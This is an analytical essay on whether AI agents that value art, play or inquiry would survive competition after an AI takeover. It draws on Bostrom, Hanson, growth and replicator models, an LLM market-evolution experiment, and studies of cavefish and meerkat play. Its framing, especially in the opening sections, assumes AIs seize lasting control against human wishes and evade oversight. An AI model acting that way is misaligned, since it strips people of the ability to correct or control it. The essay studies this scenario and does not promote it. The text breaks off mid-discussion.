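# Whether AI agents that value art, play or inquiry would survive competition after an AI takeover

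## The argument that competition removes art, play and inquiry

People write poems, play games and study the stars partly because they enjoy it, although this uses time and materials that could go to other things. Future AI systems might do something similar. If several powerful AIs were competing for energy, matter and territory, with no government above them, an AI that spent some of its resources on art would have less left for growth and defence than a rival that spent none. Over a long contest, the rival might end up with almost everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* for the descendants of humanity, including software copies of human minds. The same reasoning applies, with some changes, to AIs that have seized power.

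An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over most of the world's resources, against the wishes of humans who cannot win that control back. It is an extreme case of what policy writers call loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, defines this broader term as a state in which a system departs from its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. Even one runaway program would meet that definition. The International AI Safety Report 2026 links loss of control to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes from the same report that regaining control could be expensive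 or even impossible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the usual explanation for why an AI would want control in Patel's interview *Joe Carlsmith* (2024): power is useful for many different values. This reason applies to an AI that wants to compose music as much as to one that wants to make steel.

An AI might come to value art, play or inquiry for its own sake as a result of training. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that strategies useful for other ends may become tangled up with what an AI ultimately wants, much as they did in humans. For example, an AI in training does better at many tasks if it examines unfamiliar things before it acts. Training might then strengthen a general pull towards the unfamiliar, which could persist even where exploring brings no benefit. The result would be a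 drive a bit like curiosity, and a taste for play could grow out of practice in the same way. A simpler route would be for AIs to absorb such tastes from human writing, which is full of them. The page casts doubt on this route because picking up concerns from one's surroundings looks like a quirk of a tribal species, and an AI that had the quirk would probably lose it once it began to modify itself. These are guesses about minds that nobody has yet built. The page also warns that an AI might pursue its strange version of curiosity unconsciously and without benefiting humans, so the drive's survival would not necessarily be good.

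### Which drives and which agents

A costly non-instrumental drive is a motive to do something for its own sake when the competitive benefit doesn't make up for the resources used. Three imaginary AIs show what this definition includes and excludes.

An AI that composes music nobody hears, for example, uses computing time and energy but gains no knowledge, allies or territory from the music.

An AI that trains by playing war games against copies of itself gets better at war. If it would stop once the games taught it nothing more, it has no non-instrumental drive that puts it at a competitive disadvantage. If it keeps playing past that point because it likes to, only the extra play is a disadvantage.

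Another AI wants to turn a galaxy into art eventually, but it builds only probes and defences until its rivals are no longer a threat. It values art for its own sake as sincerely as the composer does, but during the race this takes almost no resources away from competing.

A pure competitor is an agent that puts all its resources into growth and security for as long as competition lasts, whatever its final goal. An agent that wants to make a galaxy of art is a pure competitor during the race. A locust-like agent values growth and the consumption of resources in themselves and has no further use for what it takes. The term "locust-like" comes from Carlsmith's (2025) talk *Can goodness compete?*, which compares locusts with a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with an arbitrary goal. The paperclip maximiser wants galaxies so that it can make paperclips out of them, and would find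 it crazy to burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, whereas a locust-like agent would do so gladly. Every rival in the argument below could be a pure competitor without being locust-like.

The opposite extreme is the eudaemonic agent, Bostrom's term for an agent that keeps consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. The composer is eudaemonic if it is conscious. Competition would put the same pressure on its drive to compose either way, because acting on that drive uses resources.

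### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that because evolution has led from simple replicators to minds and cultures, it will continue to lead somewhere good. He thought the past was poor evidence for this. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of progress, because only such planets have observers. Even if the rise of intelligence had been nearly inevitable, we could not infer from that what the next stage will be like. In both of his scenarios, what people value disappears without any sudden catastrophe, while wealth and complexity keep growing.

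Bostrom called one scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". In it, some uploads, which are software copies of human brains made by scanning, make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to isolate single mental abilities as modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that fit a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An upload then has little reason to know arithmetic when it can rent an arithmetic module. The same applies to language, and finally to running its own life, since an executive module could scan its goals and manage its affairs better. Uploads that still do these things themselves enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The scenario ends in a technically very advanced society with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to corporations, which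 most people value only for what they do for someone else. He grants that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly human in size, for instance if a mathematics module works well only beside the language module that fits it, but he saw no compelling reason to be confident of that.

Carlsmith's talk distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued, and this distinction reveals a gap in the story. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. An upload could likewise rent every skill from unconscious modules and spend the proceeds on conscious, playful lives. Outsourcing removes consciousness from the work, but it would disappear from the whole future only if the owners who care about such lives also lost their wealth to owners who do not.

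Bostrom called the scenario that takes this further step "All-Work-And-No-Fun". In it, agents may well stay conscious, but the activities they might pursue for their own sake dwindle, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, philosophy, scientific discovery and sport. Humans have a taste for these activities because it was adaptive in their evolutionary past, but it need not be adaptive later. Perhaps the fittest way of life in a future economy is nonstop repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Workers who take an evening off to play would then fall behind those who do not. This scenario applies most directly to AIs after a takeover because it depends on how agents spend their resources, not on which machines are conscious.

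Bostrom saw no strong reason for or against taking either outcome as the default, so he considered confidence in a good outcome misplaced. He argued more firmly that if these outcomes are the default, only a single decision-making power at the highest level, which he called a singleton, could prevent them.

### Why human leisure may be temporary

One objection is that humans have long lived under competition and have more leisure and art than ever. Bostrom answers that humanity is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's inclinations do not match what would maximise their number of descendants in present conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men want to donate. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support.

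Population growth matters for leisure because average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for about two centuries, helped by two limits on population growth. People have had only a modest desire for children, and pregnancy and childhood are slow. Either limit could fail. Some groups already want very large families. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average. Uploads and AIs would escape the biological limit entirely because they can copy themselves as adults, so their population might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, and income per mind would fall towards the cost of keeping one running.

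In *This is the Dream Time*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued from physical limits to a similar view of the present. If income doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, while the galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Growth in income per head must therefore stop eventually, and unless strong central controls prevent it, the groups that multiply fastest will bring most people near subsistence. Hanson's "dream time" is the short era before this happens, when wealth protects people from the consequences of beliefs and values that do not help them survive. He expected our distant descendants to be basically happy, so he was much less alarmed than Bostrom by a similar forecast. In *Dreamtime Drift*, he later wrote that he had thought too little about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

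Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives another reason to distrust the modern record. Technology has recently changed so fast that no set of institutions has had time to displace the others at any given level of technology. If technological change slows, there will be time for one set to displace the others through selection.

This argument explains why there is a surplus to spend and why it might disappear, but not why humans like to dance. Bostrom points out that people danced and joked in the Pleistocene, long before modern wealth, and he attributes this to the value of costly display. That leaves some hope that such habits can be useful enough to survive competition. AIs would be worse off than humans in one respect, because a population that copies itself at will would lack the small families and slow childhoods that have protected human leisure.

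### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two ways that eudaemonic agents might be outcompeted. In one, rivals gradually acquire everything these agents own, and the agents die out. In the other, the agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of total wealth keeps falling.

Extinction requires someone to take resources from their holders, through theft, conquest or some legal equivalent, whereas a share can shrink just because others grow faster. If an AI securely holds one star system and fills it with music while its rivals settle the rest of the galaxy, nobody has taken anything from it, and its music may last as long as its star. But its share of the galaxy is only about one part in a hundred billion.

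Bostrom counts both outcomes as disasters. He compares the faster-growing agents to a fire because they consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what already had an owner, and nearly everything in the universe has none. Bostrom's verdict assumes that the amount of art, play and inquiry matters, in which case the AI with one star has lost almost everything. Someone who mainly wants such things to go on existing somewhere could be fairly content with the same galaxy.

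Art, play and inquiry could also decline before any agent has grown or shrunk. Bostrom notes that powers that foresee being outcompeted may cut back on eudaemonic activity in advance. In that case the agents would survive but suppress their inclinations, and there would be very little art even though no artists had been displaced.

### From Hanson to "Meditations on Moloch"

The idea is older than Bostrom's paper. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argued that if nothing travels faster than light, a selection effect may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier of settled space behave. Bostrom cited that work and applied the concern to consciousness and leisure. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* returned to the uninhabited society and called it a Disneyland with no children. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, added that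 minds able to edit themselves and one another would remove love, family, art and hobbies, although he thought a singleton was more likely. Later that month, his essay "Meditations on Moloch" extended the point to arms races, markets and an imaginary island of rats, where a sect that gives up art to look for food slowly replaces the rats that still make art.

One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that the essay assumes wholly selfish agents, and that niceness can win if agents are only 95% selfish. That may well be right about people deciding whether to cooperate. The objection is weaker against the rat example, because a sect that gave up art out of devotion to its grandchildren would displace the artists as fast as a selfish one would.

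Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost none of them would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one chose it.

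Value erosion, a term credited to Allan Dafoe, is the lasting loss of what agents care about, caused by competition and chosen by almost no one. Competition may settle into a stable pattern that leaves no room for what the agents value, or it may change their values, so that by the time they are free to choose, they no longer want the same things. After a takeover, the relevant values are those of the AIs. If most of them would like a universe with some music in it and competition produces one without any, that is value erosion, regardless of what humans would have thought of the music.

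Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors safely. For anyone who thinks that an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three, the chance of one is at least

$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no coordination} \mid \text{no government}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage} \mid \text{neither}).$$

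Someone who puts each of these at 60% gets a lower bound of about 22%. The weak point is the word "inevitable", because competition that continues without any of the three brakes removes art only if the competitors differ, the differences last and art is a handicap. The formula assumes that these conditions hold.

### The argument in six premises

Applied to AIs after a takeover, and with nothing taken for granted, the argument runs as follows.

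1. Several independent agents remain after the takeover.
2. They differ in how much they spend on costly non-instrumental drives while competition lasts.
3. They pass these differences on to their copies and successors.
4. The spending slows an agent's growth or weakens its defence.
5. Competition lasts long enough for the effect to add up.
6. Nothing enforces a limit on what agents may do to get ahead.

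Therefore, agents that spend on art, play or inquiry end up with a very small share of all resources, or with none.

Under premise 4, agents that value art, play or inquiry lose share if they grow more slowly than their competitors, and go extinct if they are weaker. The argument does not assume that any agent is malicious or dislikes art.

Any of the six premises can fail. One AI might take over alone, or several might merge. The AIs might all decide to postpone their pleasures, and then none would use more resources on them than another. Copies might not keep the habits of their originals. Play might bring benefits that make up for the resources it uses. Competition might end early because no territory is left to claim or because defence has come to need few resources. An agreement might also hold back the fastest growers.

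The argument fails if any of its premises is false, but art, play and inquiry may still disappear. If a single AI takes everything and has no interest in music, premise 1 is false and there is no music. If every AI suppresses its drives for fear of the others, premise 2 is false, but while the fear lasts the universe looks much as it would if the AIs that compose music had lost the competition. If goals change at random from copy to copy, premise 3 is false, but a love of inquiry may gradually fade even without competition.

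## How a small cost becomes a small share

The argument's fourth premise is that spending on art, play or inquiry slows an agent's growth, and its fifth is that competition lasts long enough for the effect to add up. How long is enough depends on how much the agent spends. If a drive uses half of an agent's income, the agent would have only a tiny share of resources after its rival had doubled in size about a dozen times. A drive that uses 1% could survive until the matter within reach allowed no more growth, though it could still be lost if competition continued after that.

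### Two agents that reinvest their output

Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and each unit of resources (a solar collector, say, or a factory) produces new units at the same rate $r$. One AI is a pure competitor and puts its whole output into further growth. The other composes music, which takes a fraction $c$ of its output, and reinvests the rest. The competitor's holdings $P$ and the composer's holdings $M$ grow as

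$$\frac{dP}{dt} = rP, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = r(1-c)M.$$

While the pure competitor doubles $n$ times, the composer doubles $n(1-c)$ times, so the ratio between them becomes

$$\frac{M}{P} = 2^{-cn}.$$

The composer's share falls to 1% of the total when this ratio reaches 1 to 99, which takes $\log_2(99)/c$, or about $6.63/c$, doublings. That is 13 doublings if music takes half the composer's output, 133 if it takes 5%, and 663 if it takes 1%. The composer never gets poorer in this model. If music takes 5% of its output, it has doubled about 126 times by the time its share reaches 1%.

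The formula assumes that spending on music rises in proportion to income, which might not be true of some tastes. If the composer only ever wants one orchestra of a fixed size, the orchestra takes a shrinking share of the composer's output as that output grows. A composer that spends 5% of its initial output on music and never raises the amount falls behind at first, but eventually grows as fast as its rival and ends up with 95% as much output. So the argument works only for drives whose use of resources rises in proportion to wealth.

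In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, MIT researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) built a related model that counts generations instead of doublings. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each generation, AIs that help humans leave $1-c$ times as many successors as AIs that help nobody, where $c$ is the cost of helping. The same arithmetic applies to music, as long as it brings no benefit in return. If $c$ is 5%, the ratio of helpers to other AIs falls to $0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$ of its initial value after 50 generations. If the two groups started equal in number, helpers would fall to 1% of the total after about 90 generations. That would take about 22 to 90 years, given the three months to a year that Lo and Zhao allow for each cycle.

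This looks faster than the 133 doublings above because the first model takes the 5% out of new output, while Lo and Zhao's takes it out of everything an agent can pass on, including what it needs to replace itself. When growth is slow, losing 5% of the total can remove much of that growth. For example, a population that would otherwise grow by 10% per generation grows by only 4.5%, so the drive uses up more than half of the growth.

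### Room for about 120 doublings

It would take about 124 doublings to go from today's human-made mass to everything in the affectable universe except dark energy. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimated the mass of all human-made objects in use at about 1.1 × 10^15 kg and found that it had been doubling roughly every 20 years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimated that the affectable universe, the region that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach, holds around 10^53 kg of matter and energy. About 69% of this is dark energy, which nobody knows how to use.

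Even that number of doublings is probably too high. By Ord's figures, dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and both may be impossible to exploit. Excluding them lowers the number to 119. Measuring power instead of mass gives a similar result. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, and it would take about 111 doublings to reach the total power of all the starlight in the affectable universe, about 4 × 10^46 watts.

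These measures are crude. Most human-made mass is concrete and gravel, and AIs might start the competition with only a small part of the rest. But a thousandfold error changes the count by only ten doublings. For example, if spacecraft could travel no faster than a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach about a thousandth as much matter, which would reduce the total by ten doublings.

The table shows how a composer that starts level with a pure competitor would do at different costs.

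| Share of output spent on the drive | Doublings until the composer has 1% of the total | Composer's share after 120 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | about one part in 10^18 |
| 10% | 66 | 0.02% |
| 5% | 133 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 663 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 6,630 | 48% |

Only drives that cost more than about 5.5% fall below a 1% share before the matter runs out. Even the composer, whose drive costs 5%, would finish with something like 300 million of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate. So growth may well end before it can eliminate a low-cost drive on its own.

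The table is least reliable for the later doublings. Since nothing travels faster than light, settlers could not keep doubling their territory at a steady rate, and arriving first would eventually matter more than reinvesting the most.

### Replacement after growth ends

Once every resource has an owner, an agent can still gain at another's expense. Machines wear out and someone has to replace them, leases expire, and neighbours fight over borders. The standard description of selection in such a setting is the replicator equation,

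$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $x_i$ is the share that type $i$ holds, $f_i$ is its growth rate, and $\bar f$ is the average growth rate across all types, weighted by their shares. A type gains share whenever it grows faster than the average. For the composer and the pure competitor, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -c\,r\,x(1-x),$$

with $x$ as the composer's share. The total amount of resources appears nowhere in it. If wear and tear destroys everyone's machines at the same rate, it lowers the composer's growth rate and the average equally, and the difference between them stays as it was. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses a version with separate generations, in which a type's new share is its old share times its fitness (its rate of reproduction), divided by the average fitness. There too, the population may grow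 or shrink for outside reasons without affecting the shares.

For a drive that uses few resources, this removes most of the reassurance the table offers. Suppose the composer that spends 1% finishes the growth phase with its 30% share. Suppose also that all machinery needs replacing every ten years, and that the composer can replace only 99% as much each time as a pure competitor of the same size. Its share would fall to 1% after about 370 rounds, or 3,700 years. With a drive that uses 0.1%, the fall to 1% would take about 45,000 years. Ord notes that the smallest stars may burn for trillions of years, far longer than either period.

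The equation applies only if an agent can turn its surplus into a larger share. If the composer replaces its own worn-out machines and nobody can take its territory, the more efficient rival can't use its extra output to gain share, and the shares stay where they were when growth ended. A strong defensive advantage, one of Assadi's three brakes, would have this effect. Whether a 1% drive survives for thousands of years or for as long as the stars do therefore depends mainly on how secure property is after the race.

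With many agents instead of two, the speed of selection depends on how much they differ. Harris works from the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1972 and which relates changes in the average of any trait to fitness. Applied to agents that each leave successors in proportion to $1-c$, it gives the change in average spending per generation as

$$\Delta \bar c = -\frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{1-\bar c} + \text{changes made in copying}.$$

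The first term is selection. It is large when some agents spend a lot on play and others very little, and zero when they all spend the same. Selection therefore lowers average spending to the level of the thriftiest type present, but no further. Lo and Zhao prove the equivalent result for their helpful AIs: if helping brings the helper no net benefit, the least helpful type takes over, even if it is still somewhat helpful. If the thriftiest AI after a takeover spent 3% of its resources on play, the population would settle at 3% until a thriftier variant appeared.

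Such a variant could appear suddenly. Biological mutations are mostly small and random, but Harris points out that an AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself. In his model, average fitness can decline, since nothing forces an AI to design successors that reproduce better than it does. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies, fitness converges on the highest level that any design can reach. Exact copying would preserve a love of music within the composer's line, along with the competitive advantage of any line that lacks it.

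### Subsistence

An agent that loses share can still be growing richer, as the composer was. At subsistence, where income covers only the cost of staying in existence, it cannot. Let $m$ be the number of units that one unit of resources yields in the next generation if the agent reinvests everything. An agent that spends a fraction $c$ on its drives avoids shrinking only if $m(1-c) \geq 1$, which means

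$$c \leq 1 - \frac{1}{m}.$$

With a yield of 2, an agent could spend half its resources on games and stay the same size. With the yield of 1.12 that Lo and Zhao use in one of their simulations, the limit is about 11%, and with a yield of 1.01 it is about 1%. With a yield of 1, any spending on games makes the agent shrink. An agent that overspends by 1% per generation halves in size about every 69 generations and eventually becomes too small to keep running.

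*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment with a threshold of this sort. Twenty language-model agents with slightly different standing instructions answered arithmetic problems in a simple market. Their performance changed their balances, and a new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, using a mutated copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no opportunity to scheme or strategise, yet they evolved undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The experiment did not test a taste for art, but it shows that a bankruptcy rule can reshape a population of AIs when none of them is trying to compete.

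Unlimited copying could bring AIs' incomes down to bare running costs within days. If an AI earns a thousand times what it costs to run, and demand for its work stays the same, ten doublings of the population would eliminate the surplus. That would take 250 years for a human population that doubled every 25 years, but only ten days for AIs that doubled daily. New territory would not help for long. Bostrom points out that even settlement in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, roughly with the square of time, whereas unrestricted copying is exponential. For the same reason, he thinks a guaranteed minimum income scheme would soon go bankrupt if its recipients could copy themselves without limit.

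Competition might change what such minds are like, as well as what they have the resources to do. Assadi compares their surplus traits to the feet that whales' ancestors lost, and suggests that digital workers could evolve greater focus, more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, adds that when copies are cheap, it will often be convenient to make one for a task and turn it off afterwards. Such a copy would have no free time for anything else. It is unclear whether these workers would be happy, which depends partly on whether happiness makes them work harder.

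All this applies most clearly to minds that live by selling their labour. Some owners can be rich even when the average income is low. If the composer owns a star, a large supply of copies looking for work makes it richer, because it can hire them for almost nothing. It would approach subsistence only if it divided the star among its own copies, lost it to someone else, or had to spend nearly all of the star's output on keeping it. Malthusian copying is therefore a serious threat to drives among AI workers, but a much weaker one to drives among AI landlords whose property is secure.

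### Dropping a drive in advance

In the account so far, the agents behave the same way throughout while selection changes their shares. Capable AIs could foresee this and, as Bostrom noted, cut back on art, play or inquiry in advance, so that an otherwise slow change happens at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar pressure in races between countries, where more conscientious actors lower their standards to keep up with less conscientious ones.

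In a theoretical companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao compared natural selection with evolution in which agents also learn, and with evolution in which they also search for better behaviour. Agent-directed search adapted fastest and natural selection slowest, provided that learning closes the gap between two lineages faster than selection would. This condition is easy to meet when a drive is only a slight disadvantage. If selection against music reduces the composers' relative numbers by 5% per generation, composers that cut the resources they devote to music by a tenth each generation would already be changing faster.

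Whether an AI would want to keep a drive such as making music depends partly on how much of its resources the drive uses. If two AIs start with equal resources and both keep spending 5% on music, each has half of the total after 120 doublings. Each also has half if both give up music, but if only one does, the other ends with 1.5%. An AI that cares a great deal about its final share therefore has a reason to stop whatever the other does, even though if both stop, neither gains on the other and there is no music. If music takes only 1%, an AI that continues after the other stops can expect 30% instead of 50%, and it might accept that if it loves music. The pressure to drop a drive early is therefore strongest for drives that use a lot of resources. It would also be strong for drives that use little if the agents expected to keep competing for resources long after growth had ended.

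An agent can drop a drive by no longer acting on it or by removing it from its own motives. An AI that stops composing can start again later, so it only delays using resources on music. Removing the drive is much harder to undo, and an AI that values music has a strong reason not to do it, because its future self would no longer want to make any. To remove it anyway, the AI would have to believe that even a taste for music it never acted on put it at a disadvantage, perhaps because the taste kept distracting it from its work or because allies refused to trust an agent that might start composing again.

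### Luck and head starts

A cost of 1% is small compared with many other things that could happen to an AI competing for the universe. Lo and Zhao show that over $k$ generations the logarithm of the ratio between two types changes by $k$ times the difference in their growth rates, plus random fluctuations that grow with the square root of $k$. The difference in growth rates eventually outweighs the fluctuations, but this can take many generations. Suppose luck typically moves the ratio between composer and competitor by 10% up or down each generation. A cost of 1% then needs about 100 generations to match the typical effect of luck, and a cost of 0.1% needs about 10,000. Luck changes the ratio only when it affects the two types unequally, so a solar storm that destroyed a tenth of everyone's machines would leave the ratio unchanged.

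Selection can be slow in more complicated cases too. Lo and Zhao found that in three simulated populations, the mix of behaviours typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, to get close to its long-run level.

Luck matters most when there are few agents. In the Moran process, a simple model of a fixed-size population, a copy of one agent replaces another chosen at random at each step, and fitter agents are more likely to be copied. Suppose half the agents like music and leave 1% fewer copies as a result. In a population of 1,000, the music lovers have less than a 1% chance of eventually taking over. In a population of ten, their chance is 49%. A takeover might well leave only a handful of independent AIs, and losing a single war could matter far more than the resources any of them used for music.

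A larger starting share can outweigh a cost in the same way. Over 120 doublings, a cost of 5% shrinks the composer's holdings relative to its rival's by a factor of 64. If the composer came out of the takeover with 64 times as much as the pure competitor, the two would finish about level. If it came out with a thousand times as much, the competitor would need about 200 doublings to catch up, far more than the reachable matter allows. With a cost of 50%, the competitor would catch up after about 20 doublings.

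## What happens to costly traits in animals, markets and software

Nobody has watched AIs compete for territory after a takeover, so evidence on whether competition removes costly drives has to come from animals, markets and existing software. Cave animals have lost organs that use energy and do nothing in the dark. Young animals play, even though it uses energy and sometimes gets them killed. In theory, market competition takes money away from owners who waste it. Researchers have also begun to put language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) into small artificial worlds where an agent can starve or go bankrupt.

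A trait can disappear in several ways that look alike afterwards. Under selection, individuals don't change, but some types leave more copies than others. In training, a developer changes an agent's behaviour by reinforcing whatever gets good results. An agent can also choose to change its behaviour because of what it expects to happen. Bostrom's argument is mainly about selection, so evidence about training or deliberate choice bears on it less directly.

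### Eyes in cavefish

The Mexican tetra is a small fish that lives in rivers and caves. The river fish can see and many of the cave fish are blind, but the two can still interbreed. Eyes are an organ rather than a drive such as curiosity, but in a dark cave they use energy without helping the fish. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2015) calculates that in a one-gram fish, the eyes and the part of the brain that serves them account for 15% of the energy the fish burns at rest. In an 8.5-gram fish they account for only 5%, because the eyes and brain are smaller relative to the body.

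Cave fish have also saved energy by losing a daily rhythm in their metabolism, in addition to their eyes. River fish still have this rhythm and use more oxygen during what would be daytime, even in constant darkness. *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014) reports that the loss saved cave fish 27% of their energy when river and cave fish each lived under their natural light conditions.

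Biologists still disagree about whether cave fish lost their eyes because competition removed a trait that used energy and had no benefit. Damaged eye genes harm a fish's chances in a river but not in a cave, so in a cave the damage can build up over generations even if eyes take no energy to keep. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, think that both this process and selection probably contributed significantly. They point out that few studies have checked whether the caves are short of food. Charles Breder, who knew the fish in their caves better than most, doubted that they were. Cave fish embryos still begin to build eyes, which later degenerate, so any energy saved probably comes from not maintaining them.

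Eyes may also have disappeared as a side effect. A gene called *sonic hedgehog* is more active in cave fish embryos than in river fish embryos. Raising its activity affects the jaws and the number of taste buds, which may help a fish feed in the dark. It also makes the eyes degenerate. If selection favoured better feeding, the fish could have lost their eyes even if the eyes used little energy. Culver and colleagues caution that separate genes close together could explain some of the evidence for such links.

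Another blind cave fish, *Eigenmannia*, keeps an organ that uses far more energy than eyes do. It senses its surroundings by generating an electric field, which can take up to a quarter of its energy budget. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that the cave population produces stronger fields on average than its nearby river relatives. The paper infers that the cave fish must have enough food and probably didn't lose their eyes to save energy. That doesn't quite follow, because even a hungry fish might benefit from spending a quarter of its energy on the sense it uses to get around. Still, the case shows that high energy use alone doesn't eliminate a trait.

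In *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) modeled a cave population of tetra in which sighted fish keep arriving from the river and breeding with the cave fish, diluting the genes for blindness. They estimate that for the tetra to go blind, blindness would need to give an advantage of at least 0.5% per generation, and perhaps as much as 50%. Without any advantage, and with a mutation rate of one in a million, a blindness gene could become the majority version only if fewer than about one adult in a million came from the river each generation.

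Even weak selection probably had enough time to work. The most comprehensive estimate that Culver and colleagues cite is that cave and river fish split 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, although another study suggests the split was as recent as 20,000 years ago. In a population that reproduces by simple copying and receives no immigrants, a type with a 1% advantage grows from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations.

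Unlike the fish, AIs could be copied exactly, so a taste for music would not decay merely because nothing maintained it. It could still disappear if it came bundled with a trait that selection removed. If a training process kept producing new AIs that liked music, this immigration might keep the taste in the population indefinitely, despite a small disadvantage.

### Play and whether it pays

Play is a closer comparison than eyes, since it is a drive and animals appear to enjoy it. Its harms are well documented. *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, Llamazares-Martín and Palagi's review of play in sea lions, fur seals and walruses, describes a 1991 study by Harcourt of South American sea lions that hunt young fur seals. The sea lions killed 26 young seals in 102 recorded attacks, and 85% of those killed were playing in tidal pools at the time. How much of the danger was due to play depends on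 how much of their time in the pools the seals spent playing. The review also reports that energetic play slows growth in young Assamese macaques, and that males play more than females and lose more growth.

Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002), in *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats*, gave wild meerkats extra food for 48 weeks to test whether a lack of energy limits play. The fed animals played more than twice as much as the others. A shorter feeding experiment showed that the increase came partly from the extra energy, and not only from time saved on foraging. Individual meerkats changed their behaviour, and no type of meerkat replaced another. Hungry meerkats keep the inclination to play but act on it less, much as an AI might compose less when resources were short.

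Because play was costly, Sharpe and colleagues concluded that it must be adaptive. Lynda Sharpe then spent years looking for the benefit. In *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007), she describes following 45 pups from eight litters through their lives. Meerkats spend about 3% of the day play-fighting, but some pups played twice as much as others in the same litter, so she could compare them. Pups that played more were no less aggressive and no more helpful to their group. They also didn't tend to leave home with their favourite playmates. Sharpe reports in her thesis, *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* (2005), that play-fighting didn't make meerkats better at real fighting either. The animals that eventually won the dominant breeding position had played no more than the littermates they defeated. She concluded that play most likely helps the cerebral cortex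 to grow, basing this on the general features of play and on research on rats.

In brown bears, by contrast, cubs that played more in their first summer were more likely to survive their first year, according to *The Role of Play in the Social Development of Grey Seal Pups*. The National Institute for Play says a ten-year field study by Robert Fagen on Admiralty Island in Alaska linked play to long-term survival. *Juvenile survival and benefits of play behavior in brown bears*, by Fagen and Fagen, came out of this research. The meerkat experiment suggests another possible explanation, that well-fed cubs both play more and survive better. Stopping some cubs from playing could show whether play itself or food explains the link, but Sharpe notes that nobody has managed this with young mammals without disrupting their lives so much that the results are meaningless.

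The meerkat studies don't prove that a useless pleasure can survive natural selection. Sharpe tested only some of the more than thirty benefits that biologists have proposed for play, and a benefit too small to detect in 45 pups could still make up for the 3% of the day they spend playing. We also can't conclude that play must have a benefit because selection would otherwise have removed it. That argument assumes that selection removes useless pleasures, which is the question in dispute.

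*The practicality of practice*, which models the function of play, notes that mammals play mostly when young and cites the suggestion that this is because their mothers' milk gives them a reliable supply of energy. A copied AI would have no such childhood, and the nearest equivalent would be an income that no rival could take away.

### Employers who pay for a taste

In the 1950s, the economist Gary Becker applied a similar argument to prejudice in hiring, which hardly anyone would want to preserve. An employer who pays higher wages to avoid hiring a group they dislike is spending money on a preference that brings in no revenue. A rival without the prejudice can hire the rejected workers for less, charge lower prices and expand. With enough such rivals, the prejudiced employer should lose their share of the market.

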